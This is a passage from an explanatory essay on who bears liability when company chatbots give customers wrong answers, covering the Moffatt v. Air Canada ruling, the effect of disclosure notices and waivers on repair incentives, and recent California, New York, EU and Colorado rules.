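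The airline argued that Moffatt could have read the correct page. It also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took the second argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It held Air Canada responsible for what the chatbot told customers because the chatbot was part of the website, and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make that information accurate. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. The tribunal awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

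The tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's statements, even though it noted that both sides implicitly agreed that Moffatt had not been chatting with an employee. However, the decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada had not supplied the contract terms it might have relied on, so the case doesn't settle whether a carefully written disclaimer would have protected the airline.

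An identity notice alone should not shift responsibility for a chatbot's errors from the company to its customers. Customers can't avoid a wrong answer if they don't know which answer is wrong, and checking everything would defeat the purpose of asking. The company can test the chatbot, correct its sources and switch it off. In terms of the path model of blame, the company still has both the obligation and the capacity to prevent errors after it gives notice.

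A waiver would also reduce the company's incentive to make repairs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the missing street in Leon's database costs 50 customers $100 each, and that repairing it costs $3,000. A company that had to compensate them in full would make the repair, because compensation would cost $5,000. If a notice halved the compensation to $2,500, the company would save $500 by leaving the database as it was. In general, a company that considers only its own costs will make a repair if

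repair cost < share of the loss it must pay × total loss

Here the repair is worthwhile for the company only if it expects to pay more than 60% of the loss. Courts or juries becoming somewhat more lenient after a notice would be enough to do damage, even if the waiver didn't remove all liability.

A company that discloses its bot can still be liable for what the bot tells people. SB 243 preserves a company's duties under other laws, and the Commission stresses that complying with Article 50 does not make an AI system's use or output lawful. California's 2019 law does protect a company that discloses its bot, but only from liability under that law for hiding it.

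The penalties in these laws do not compensate customers for ordinary errors either. The European penalties are administrative fines. In New York, only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $15,000 a day, and the money goes to a suicide prevention fund, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. SB 243 lets users injured by a violation of that law sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A user who received a proper notice and then a wrong answer has to rely on consumer, contract or negligence law, as Moffatt did.

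Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* describes a separate California law, in force since January 2026, on lawsuits over harm from AI. Defendants who developed, modified or used the AI can't escape liability by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, but they can still argue that they took proper care or that someone else was at fault.

Nguyen and colleagues report that a 2026 Colorado law divides fault between the developers of automated decision-making technology and its deployers, the organisations that use it, according to their relative fault. If a lender used a biased scoring tool, for example, a court might find the developer 70% at fault for building it badly and the lender 30% for ignoring warning signs. This keeps the fault with parties that can pay and could have prevented the harm, whereas mock jurors often shifted an AI's share to users or victims. But the rule covers only claims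 under the state's antidiscrimination law about consequential decisions that the technology materially influenced, so it would not help a customer whose electricity contract Leon failed to transfer.
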